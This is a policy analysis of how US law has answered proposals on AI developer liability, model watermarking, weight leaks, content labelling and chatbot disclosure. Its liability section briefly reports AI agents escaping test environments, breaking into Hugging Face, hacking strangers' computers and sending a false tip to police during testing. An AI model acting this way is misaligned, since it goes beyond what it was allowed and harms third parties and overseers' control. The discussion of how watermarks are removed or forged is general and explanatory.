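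Passing a law will be harder. Conner named two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with powerful models and the president's power to restrict them. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January, and Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could veto any bill that limits his control over releases, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. A law that combined a power to block dangerous models with court review might have the best chance, because it would offer something to the White House, the companies and their critics.

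The national AI agency is *proposed*. Members of Congress have introduced bills for commissions with some of its functions, but Congress has not created a regulator with the powers in Korinek's blueprint. The licence is apparently *in force* in a much weaker form, as a voluntary pre-release review backed by the threat of export controls. In October 2023, FLI requested a mandatory federal licence with public conditions and an independent body to run it. Such a licence exists only in outline, and the closest bill would require developers to take part in tests but not to pass them.

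## Liability for harm caused by AI

Liability law, unlike a licensing system, lets a company decide whether to release a model, but the company may have to pay for the harm the model causes. FLI's fourth recommendation would have made many AI developers pay even if they had been careful. Congress has not passed such a law. But in autumn 2026 the Trump administration began promoting liability as its alternative to new safety rules, and members of both parties drafted bills to make developers easier to sue.

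### What FLI recommended

Suppose that Larch, the invented company from earlier examples, supplies its model to a travel agency for booking trips, and the model empties a customer's bank account. Under the law of *negligence*, the customer must show that Larch or the agency failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss.

Under *product liability*, the customer must show that the product was defective, meaning badly made, badly designed or sold without adequate warnings. A manufacturer is liable for a badly made product even if the manufacturer was careful. For design and warnings, most American courts apply a test closer to negligence, such as whether a safer design was reasonably available.

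Under full *strict liability*, the customer only has to prove that the model caused the loss. American courts have traditionally reserved this rule for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

In the policy paper, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for strict liability "at a minimum" for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to serve critical functions. It defined critical functions as those that could materially affect people's wellbeing or rights. Developers would pay for harm to individuals and property, and to "communities, and society". FLI did not explain who could sue on behalf of society or how a court would calculate the damages.

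FLI thought ordinary law would leave gaps because developers do not fully understand how their systems behave. The systems can also change after a company sells them, people use them in ways nobody planned, and they interact with other AI systems. It is hard to show that a company was careless about behaviour nobody expected. FLI mentioned new plug-ins that let ChatGPT order food and book travel, which made it even harder to tell whether the developer, the deployer or the user was at fault.

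FLI proposed *joint and several liability* for that problem. Under this rule, a victim can collect all the damages from any one of the companies responsible, and that company then has to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court awards the customer $10 million and finds Larch 70% responsible. Larch would normally owe $7 million, and the customer would lose the other $3 million if the travel agency were bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, Larch would have to pay the full $10 million. FLI would have applied this rule whenever the developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised the deployment.

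FLI's reasoning does not quite match its recommendation of strict liability. It wrote that companies should face a cost "for failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence. The case for strict liability has to be that courts are bad at recognising a lack of diligence.

### When a precaution pays

Suppose Larch can spend $10 million on a precaution that reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. Society should want Larch to take it, because it prevents $20 million of expected harm. The table shows what Larch would expect to pay victims under different rules.

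| Rule | Without the precaution | With it | Saving | Does Larch take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Negligence, victims can always prove carelessness | $30 million | $0 | $30 million | Yes |
| Negligence, victims can prove it a quarter of the time | $7.5 million | $0 | $7.5 million | No |
| Strict liability, but Larch has only $200 million to lose | $6 million | $2 million | $4 million | No |

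Negligence works well if victims can prove carelessness often enough, which in this example means at least a third of the time. That may be difficult when the developer holds the test results and the records of what the model did. Strict liability also makes Larch count the $10 million of expected harm that remains after the precaution, so Larch has a reason to consider whether to release the model at all.

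The last row shows the main weakness of strict liability. A company cannot lose more than it has, so it ignores the part of the harm it could not pay for. Larch would need at least $500 million at stake for the precaution to be worth its cost. A law could achieve this by requiring Larch to carry insurance. If the insurer covered the full $1 billion and charged according to risk, the precaution would reduce the annual premium by about $20 million. But the insurer would need to know that the risk had fallen from 3% to 1%, and it has almost no past AI disasters from which to estimate either figure. Outside audits could at least confirm that Larch had taken the precaution.

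Insurance also has limits. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* proposed strict liability for disasters so large that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb" them. The size of these losses is a good reason not to leave them with the victims, but it also means that the developer could not pay. If a disaster would cost far more than a company is worth, making it worse does not increase what the company expects to pay.

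Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Suppose ten such accidents happen for every $1 billion disaster, and the precaution reduces the probability of each one from 30% to 10%. If a court charged Larch an extra $100 million per accident, the precaution would again save $20 million, and Larch could afford to pay. This works only for disasters that tend to be preceded by smaller accidents, so governments would need rules that apply before release for the others.

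### FLI narrows its proposal

FLI soon stopped proposing the same rule for all general-purpose systems. Its *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), a response to the Senate's AI roadmap, proposed strict liability only for models trained with more than about 10²⁵ FLOP or with equivalent capabilities. For models trained with roughly 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it proved otherwise. More specialised systems would follow the existing law of their field, such as medicine or finance.

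The presumption is a sensible compromise. It moves the burden of proof to the company, which has the evidence. Victims would probably win more often than under the approach in the third row of the table, but a careful developer could still defend itself.

For the largest models, FLI relied on the legal test for an abnormally dangerous activity. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "of common usage". FLI compared advanced AI to a nuclear power plant, where an accident is unlikely but could be extremely severe. It argued that training such models was uncommon because only a handful of companies could afford it. A defendant could answer that using the models is very common, and that most of the harm occurs when they are used.

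FLI divided its demand for liability again in 2026. Its strict liability proposal now covers catastrophic harm, while its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, deals with defective frontier models more generally. The bill would classify these models as products and their developers as manufacturers, but victims would still have to show a defect. Courts would consider how well the developer had tested the model, protected it from theft and enabled people to stop it.

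Several of the bill's clauses address the gaps FLI described in 2023. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and if it could not produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. Contracts that pass a developer's liability on to its customers would be void. The bill would address the problem of proof in the example above, but it does not require insurance.

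### Section 230

Washington's first attempt to address AI liability concerned Section 230, part of a 1996 law. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but usually not Facebook. It is unclear whether Section 230 protects AI companies. A chatbot writes new text, which suggests that its owner provided the information, but it writes in response to a user's request and sometimes mostly repeats what others have published.

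In June 2023, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced *S. 1993* (2023), a two-clause bill that would have removed Section 230 immunity from any claim involving an online service's "use or provision" of generative AI. It would have kept the separate protection for services that remove offensive material in good faith. Blumenthal called the bill a first step towards wider rules, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, published by Hawley's office.

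The bill would have removed one defence, but to hold a developer liable, a victim would still have had to prove negligence, a defect or some other legal wrong. It was also broad, because the word "use" could cover a social network that only translated a user's post with AI.

R Street, a free-market think tank, opposed the bill. Its *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* argued that the person who misuses a tool such as ChatGPT should be liable, rather than the tool's maker. That is reasonable when a user deliberately writes a libel with the chatbot, but not when the chatbot invents one in answer to an innocent question.

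When Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, groups that seldom agree opposed it together. The American Civil Liberties Union, Americans for Prosperity and others warned of damage to free expression and innovation, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The bill never left committee and died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

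The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 would have let both the oversight body it proposed and private citizens sue companies whose AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other recognised harm. It also repeated that Section 230 should not apply to AI, but it did not call for strict liability.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the first Senate bill to include something close to FLI's recommendation. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let victims sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. In the last case, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care".

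The bill's strict liability for defects is narrower than FLI's strict liability for harm, because a victim must still persuade a court that the model was unreasonably dangerous. The bill is broader in other ways. It covers nearly all AI software, not just general-purpose or critical systems, and it counts financial loss and emotional distress as harm. Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising ability was not part of the design.

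A company that deploys someone else's AI would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer would be liable instead, so victims could still collect. This rule might also discourage American companies from building on Chinese models, because they could end up paying for harm caused by a defect in the model. When both companies were at fault, each would be liable only for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused, which is weaker than what FLI wanted.

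The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warned that this could be unfair to developers. FLI's model bill covers only harm that happens after it becomes law. The Senate sent the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee, where it remained in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

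Other legislators wanted to give developers more protection. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill to shield developers from many lawsuits over the use of AI in professions such as medicine and law, if they disclosed enough about their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes this kind of immunity as a "carrot" to encourage openness. In the example above, immunity would reduce Larch's expected payments whether or not it took the precaution, so the disclosures would have to provide the incentive for precaution that lawsuits no longer did.

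### Lawsuits instead of rules

The White House also leaned towards protecting developers at first. In its March 2026 policy framework, it urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers responsible when others misused their tools, The Fulcrum reported.

The administration sounded very different by September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and added that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate".

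The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a developer whose agents escape is not the victim of someone else's misuse. But the administration has not proposed a liability law, and existing law may not cover such cases. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person chose the target. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anyone being legally responsible.

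A company in Hugging Face's position could try to sue for negligence. It would have to show that OpenAI built its test environment carelessly, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in such cases. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful a developer has to be.

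On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Anthropic had just revealed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The Force threatened unspecified consequences for companies that failed to comply, but victims need a law that lets them sue.

That autumn, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill under which developers and operators of AI agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This is a negligence standard, so it would not require proof of intent.

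The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has released only as a draft, is closer to FLI's recommendation because it would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a way for third parties to sue, so it could help people who never chose to use the AI that harmed them.

Democrats plan liability legislation for the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Bessent's statements might make it awkward for President Trump to veto such a bill, though he could still object to its details.

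### The fight over state law

Until Congress acts, most victims have to rely on state law, which has always governed most claims for negligence and defective products. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" (ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*).

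Several drafts since then have combined federal duties with limits on the states:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state laws but let states offer greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- The Great American AI Act, the House draft on audits, would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".
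- A Senate draft from September would combine a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
- The Frontier Act would override a narrower set of state laws, but with no time limit. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that if a court struck down its federal duties, the limits on states could remain in force alone.

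Ordinary negligence and product liability law would probably survive most of these proposals because it applies to every industry. FLI's model bill is more likely to be overridden because it singles out frontier developers. If a state passed the bill in 2027, Congress could already have preempted it.

### What the courts have decided

Courts have begun to apply existing law to chatbots without new legislation from Congress. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies and Google for negligence and for selling a defective product. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a Character Technologies chatbot. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech.

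In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She allowed the product liability claims to the extent they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) concludes from the case that a court may treat a chatbot as a product, not merely as a service or a form of expression. This matters because service providers are usually liable only if they were negligent.

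The ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove her claims. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot was defective or caused her son's death. The settlement compensates the families but gives other courts little guidance.

OpenAI faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued the company for negligence and strict product liability. Other families sued that November.

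An earlier case against OpenAI shows how much a fault standard can protect developers. ChatGPT had given a journalist a false report that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent and partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. The journalist had not believed the accusation, so Walters might have recovered little under any rule. But someone who was actually harmed by a similar false report could also lose if the developer had taken the usual precautions.

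These cases make product liability a real risk for companies that sell chatbots to the public. They give much less guidance on liability when an AI agent damages a stranger's computers, the situation that worried policymakers in Washington in 2026.

### Objections

R Street warned in 2023 that removing Section 230 protection from generative AI "could stop the next digital revolution before it starts". AI's progress since then does not test that prediction, because Congress never removed the protection. The economic argument for the prediction is sound up to a point. Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million, gives the public another $100 million in benefits and causes $30 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it might not release it, even though society as a whole would be better off if it did.

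The developer could charge its customers more to cover damages, since they gain so much. Higher prices would not help if most of the benefit went to people who never paid, as with medical research. But shielding the developer from liability leaves victims to bear the losses while others benefit, and a government that wants to support useful AI could subsidise it more fairly with taxes.

Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because they may earn nothing from a model, cannot see who uses it and cannot withdraw it after an accident. In 2024 FLI wanted advanced open-weight models to be tested thoroughly in secure environments, and developers to be liable if they failed to take all reasonable measures to stop others from retraining their models for illegal purposes. Its 2026 bill would excuse a developer if someone else's unforeseeable changes caused the harm, but not if the developer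 should have known that releasing the model would make those changes possible. Developers generally know that users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so this exception would rarely help them.

FLI can reply that its bill covers only models capable of serious harm, but a university or small company probably could not insure against everything strangers might do with its model. A fixed standard for testing before release would give such developers a clearer way to comply.

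Even under strict liability, civil courts normally require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a model that explains how to attack power stations raises the yearly chance of an attack from 4% to 6%. If an attack happens, there is only a one-in-three chance that the model caused it. A victim with no better evidence would lose, and the developer would pay nothing even though its model increased the risk.

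In many cases, courts could use the logs that FLI's bill requires to determine whether an attacker had used the model. These logs would not exist if the attacker ran a copy on their own computer. Courts could instead make the developer pay a third of the damages in every such case, so that its payments matched the risk it added. Neither the AI LEAD Act nor FLI's model bill proposes this.

The AI LEAD Act would impose a narrower form of strict liability on developers than FLI recommended, and a weaker form of joint and several liability. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The federal government has adopted neither form of liability, and current lawsuits rest on state law that predates FLI's recommendation.

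## Watermarks, leaked models and AI-generated content

FLI's fifth recommendation asked governments to require hidden watermarks in AI models so that a company could identify and sue anyone who leaked its model. The seventh also involves watermarks, but these are meant to help the public tell whether a picture, recording or piece of writing was AI-generated. The US government largely ignored the first idea and took up the second, though no federal law yet requires AI companies to label what their models produce.

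### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to academics, government bodies and other researchers, who had to apply for access and could not use it commercially. Within days someone posted the model's files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download files directly from each other. According to VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then publicly available.

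Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent copyright complaints to websites that hosted the files. These complaints could get individual pages taken down, but a torrent has no central copy to delete. When FLI published its policy paper in April, Meta still did not know who had leaked the model.

The Future of Life Institute argued that companies may not have enough reason to protect their models. This is plausible because a company loses some business when its model leaks, while other people suffer most of the harm if criminals use it.

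### What a mark in a model can show

FLI based its proposal on a review of the research. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) describes two main ways to mark a model.

The first is to write a code into the model's parameters. A large model has billions of parameters, and slight changes to a few hardly affect its answers. A code of 17 binary digits can distinguish 131,072 copies. That would have been enough to give every LLaMA applicant a different code, since Meta (2023) counted just over 100,000 requests. But the owner can read the code only with access to the model's files.

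The second way is to train the model to respond oddly to certain inputs, called trigger data. Suppose Larch, the invented company from earlier examples, writes 20 nonsense questions and trains its model to answer each with a particular colour from a list of ten. Larch later suspects that a rival's chatbot runs on a stolen copy, so it asks the chatbot the same questions. An unmarked model choosing colours at random would match about two of Larch's answers on average, and its chance of matching 15 or more is about one in 100 billion. Larch can run this test over the internet without seeing the rival's files.

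Neither method would have helped Meta much if every copy of LLaMA had carried the same mark, because nobody doubted that the model was Meta's. To trace the leak, Meta would have needed a different mark for each recipient, as Boenisch explains, and FLI did not explicitly ask for this. Even a unique mark shows only whose copy leaked, not whether the recipient posted it or a hacker took it from the recipient's computer.

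Watermarks can also fail. A thief can train the model further to try to erase the mark, and two recipients who compare their copies can see where the codes differ. Someone without the files can train an imitation on the model's answers, and Boenisch warns that the mark may not carry over to the imitation. Her review covers only models that sort inputs into categories, so FLI was applying its findings to a different kind of system.

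The Future of Life Institute wrote that watermarks give "effective protection against stealing", because they allow legal action against leakers. Boenisch says more cautiously that a watermark does not prevent theft but can help the owner recognise a stolen copy. The prospect of being traced would probably make a university researcher more careful with a model, but it would not deter a foreign intelligence service, which has little to fear from an American lawsuit. Identifying the leaker also does not get the model back once thousands of people have a copy.

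### Open release and the security of weights

On 18 July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and let people download its parameters for free for research and commercial use. Meta argued that this was safer because thousands of developers could test the model and fix its problems. Since Meta gave the model away, there was no leaker for a watermark to trace. A watermark could at most help Meta show that someone was using Llama 2 in breach of its terms.

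The release of Llama 2 also showed that FLI's fifth recommendation addressed too narrow a problem. People can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and misuse it whether the developer published it or a thief did. Watermarks are useful mainly for models that a company keeps secret or shares with a few partners.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already focused on the decision to release LLaMA rather than on the leaker. In a 6 June letter to Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023), they complained that LLaMA would write a message from a fraudster posing as someone's son to ask for money, while ChatGPT refused. They thought Meta should have expected the model to spread. They asked how many researchers had received it, how Meta had vetted them, and whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers, but they did not ask about watermarks.

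Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the senators' letter to Meta a threat to open-source AI, according to the institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The senators acknowledged that open models help outsiders find flaws, and they only asked for information. But a company can reasonably feel pressure when the leaders of a Senate subcommittee suggest it was reckless to share a model.

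The White House tried to prevent leaks rather than trace them. In the 2023 voluntary commitments, made three days after the release of Llama 2, Meta and six other companies promised to protect the parameters, or "weights", of unreleased models as carefully as their most valuable trade secrets. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists three measures: limiting access to staff who need it, watching for insider threats, and storing the weights in a secure environment. The promise covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and it left companies free to publish their weights.

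Executive Order 14110 required the largest developers to report on the security of their model weights and directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of openly available weights (Federal Register, 2023). In its July 2024 report, the department advised against restricting open models for now and recommended that the government monitor them.

Better security is more useful than a watermark because it can stop a leak before copies spread. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put its fifth recommendation under a heading about measures to "prevent and track" leaks, but the requirements it wanted governments to impose would mainly have helped with tracking. By June 2024, the summary of recommendations that FLI sent to the Senate no longer included model watermarks.

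### Signed records and hidden marks

FLI wanted governments to fund research and develop standards so that "a reasonable person" could tell whether something online was synthetic or digitally altered. It also wanted the methods to protect the creator's privacy and freedom of expression. Signed metadata and watermarks are now the dominant techniques.

Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the time someone took a photograph. To create signed metadata, a camera or an AI image generator records what made the file and when. It then computes a hash of the image, which changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record is genuine and that the image has not changed since it was signed. Editing software can add its own signed entry for each change. The best-known standard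 comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies.

Although a signature is very hard to forge, it is very easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many websites remove metadata when a user uploads a picture. People can also misrepresent a picture that has a valid signature, for example by presenting a genuine photograph of one riot as a photograph of another.

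A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. For example, an image generator can slightly change the pattern of light and dark across a whole picture in a way that software can detect but people cannot see. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) suggests using watermarks and metadata together, with the watermark as a backup if the metadata is lost.

Missing marks are harder to interpret. Suppose AI made 30 of every 100 pictures on a website, and 24 of those 30 carry a mark. Then six of the 76 unmarked pictures, or about 8%, are AI-generated. That figure is useful for ordinary pictures but not for a suspicious video of a politician, because someone who wants to deceive voters will choose a tool that leaves no mark.

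### How a text watermark works

Text has no pixels to adjust, and readers notice small changes to it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, found a way to hide a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a score. The watermark adds three steps:

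1. A program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
2. It slightly raises the scores of the green tokens.
3. The model picks the next token as usual, and the program makes new lists for the one after that.

When several words would fit, the model now tends to choose a green one. When only one word makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack", its score is usually so high that the model chooses it even if it isn't green. A person who does not know the lists uses green words only as often as chance would predict. To check a text, a detector recreates the lists and counts the green words, which requires the rule for making the lists but not the model.

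The detector then calculates how far the count is from chance. If a text has *T* words, of which *G* are green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the test is

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Suppose each word has a 50% chance of being green, and 140 words in a 200-word text are green. Chance alone would produce about 100, with a typical variation (the standard deviation) of √50, or about 7. So z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7. About one in 130 million texts written without the watermark would score this high.

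The length of the text matters a great deal. The table keeps the share of green words at 70%.

| Length | Green words | z | Chance of scoring this high without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 35 | 2.8 | 1 in 430 |
| 100 words | 70 | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 words | 140 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |

A short social media post is therefore much harder to identify than an essay. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested treating a text as watermarked if z is above 4. In their experiment, this rule caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages. Most of the failures occurred when the model had little choice of words, for instance because it was repeating memorised text.

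The same rule should wrongly flag about 3 in every 100,000 texts that people write. If schools checked a million honest essays, about 30 students would face a false accusation. The real number could be higher. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which proposes a competing method, found that the test produced more false alarms than its formula predicts. Repetition may be one cause, because a phrase that happens to be green counts as evidence of a watermark each time the writer uses it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting repeated phrases only once.

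Researchers still use this test, for example in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026). But it works best on unaltered text, because editing replaces some of the green words and a thorough paraphrase can replace most of them. NIST reported in November 2024 that researchers had consistently found most watermarks vulnerable to removal, in images as well as text. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) adds that attackers can work out the rule behind some watermarks and then remove or forge them.

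Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, worries about forgery, such as an adversary publishing a false statement with a hidden White House watermark. He says errors are so common that watermarks provide "basically zero information", according to TRAILS's *The Inside Scoop on Watermarking and Content Authentication*. That goes too far for people who don't try to hide what they are doing, such as a student who pastes in a chatbot's essay, but it is much closer to the truth for professional propagandists. They can also avoid watermarks entirely by running an open-weight model on their own computers and switching off the program that the watermark depends on.

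Companies have been more willing to mark images than text. OpenAI began attaching signed metadata to images from ChatGPT in 2024, and Google has developed SynthID watermarks for images, audio, video and text. OpenAI also built a text watermark for ChatGPT, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the company had not released it, partly because many users said they would use a watermarked ChatGPT less. A company that watermarks text when its rivals do not may lose customers to them, which is a good argument for a rule that applies to all companies.

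### Chatbots that admit what they are

FLI's seventh recommendation also called for more "bot-or-not" laws, which require a company to disclose that a customer is talking to a machine. California had enforced a limited version since 2019. Nearly every country had accepted the principle in a UNESCO agreement on AI ethics, and FLI wanted governments to make that agreement binding. Disclosure is probably the easiest part of the recommendation to carry out, because a company always knows when its customers are talking to a chatbot.

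FLI was also worried about chatbots with conflicts of interest. A company could design a chatbot to favour one airline when it books flights, or to prefer diagnoses that lead to more profitable drugs. FLI wanted companies, at a minimum, to disclose such conflicts next to the affected answer, and ideally wanted the law to require AI systems to put the user's interests first. The issue became more pressing in early 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence the answers, but users cannot easily check the second promise.

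The strictest rule would apply to fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and financial advisers who must act in their clients' interests. A fiduciary who relied on AI would have to show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the AI would be as loyal and careful as a human professional. Almost nobody could prove this about a current model. FLI also proposed a more practical fallback. If the fiduciary could not prove it, any breach of duty by the AI would count as the fiduciary's own, which would give advisers a strong reason to check the AI's work.

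### Labels in Washington

In their voluntary commitments of July 2023, the companies promised to develop watermarks or provenance records for AI-generated audio and visual content. The promise did not cover text or content that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. The mark had to identify the service or model but not the user, which met part of FLI's concern about privacy. The companies also promised tools for checking whether a particular service had made a piece of content. An official quoted in The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023) said "there is technical work to be done".

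In September 2023 the Blumenthal–Hawley framework called for watermarks or similar disclosures on deepfakes, realistic fakes of real people, and for notices telling users that they were dealing with an AI. Executive Order 14110 followed in October, but section 4.5 of the order did not require any company to label anything. Instead, it set out a sequence of work for the government:

1. Within 240 days, the Commerce Department would report on ways to label, detect and trace synthetic content.
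2. Within another 180 days, it would write guidance on those methods.
3. Within 180 days of that, the White House budget office would tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content.

Two Stanford researchers wrote in Tech Policy Press that the order gave official backing to what had mostly been an industry effort. The order's deadlines allowed the last step to come as late as June 2025, five months after President Trump revoked it.

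The first step did produce something lasting, a report on synthetic content that NIST released in draft in April 2024 and published that November. NIST concluded that no single technique offers a complete solution and that most techniques might be years from widespread use on mobile devices. In a footnote, it described watermarking a model as a different task and excluded it from the report.

Bills since then have mostly gone further than FLI did in 2023, when it asked for research and standards. By 2024, FLI wanted mandatory provenance records that are as hard to remove as current science allows, and it supported an early version of the AI Labeling Act. Senators Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii), John Curtis (R-Utah) and Mark Warner (D-Virginia) introduced a new version in June 2026. It covers audio, video and images, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force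 AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026), and its supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* would require two labels on each piece of AI-generated content, one that people can see and one that software can read. The second would identify the system and version used, and the date and time. Companies would have to make sure a detection tool was available. Large online platforms could not remove the labels and would have to show users which content was synthetic. They would also have to try to counter the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when they can dismiss a real recording as fake.

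The bill tries to stop people from removing labels by making it illegal. A person who knowingly falsified labels to deceive others, or sold a tool designed mainly to strip them, could owe up to $25,000 per violation. Researchers could still remove labels to test them. These penalties might drive removal tools out of American app stores, but they would have little effect on anonymous developers abroad.

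Two other bills take a similar approach:

- The COPIED Act, a Senate bill from April 2025, would require AI tools to let users attach provenance information to their content. Congress Docket's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) shows no action since its introduction.
- A House bill from April 2026 would have NIST set up task forces on technical standards and would require disclosures on AI-generated audio and visual content (Congress Docket's *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026)). According to S&P Global, its duties for platforms would apply to those with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users.

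The one federal law in this area applies to harmful content whether or not it is labeled. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Removal helps victims more than a label would, because a fake intimate picture can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake.

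A requirement that chatbots disclose that they are AI has come closest to becoming law, but only for children. In June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, an online safety package. It would require chatbot providers to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, not a person or a licensed professional, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The AI Labeling Act would extend disclosure to users of all ages. The closest proposal on loyalty is the People-First Chatbot Act, a House bill that would stop companies from using people's conversations for targeted advertising and from implying that a chatbot's advice is equivalent to a lawyer's or a doctor's. That is much less than a duty to put the user first, which no federal bill appears to contain.

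FLI's proposal for watermarks in models has been *raised* at most, since NIST mentioned the technique only to set it aside and no federal bill appears to require it. The companies' promise to protect unreleased weights was *adopted*, but it is a different measure with a similar aim. The federal government *adopted* a weaker version of FLI's proposal on AI-generated content through the voluntary commitments on audio and visual content and the work on standards under Executive Order 14110. Mandatory labels and a general rule on chatbot disclosure are *proposed* in bills that face the same January 2027 deadline as the others.

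## Public money for safety research

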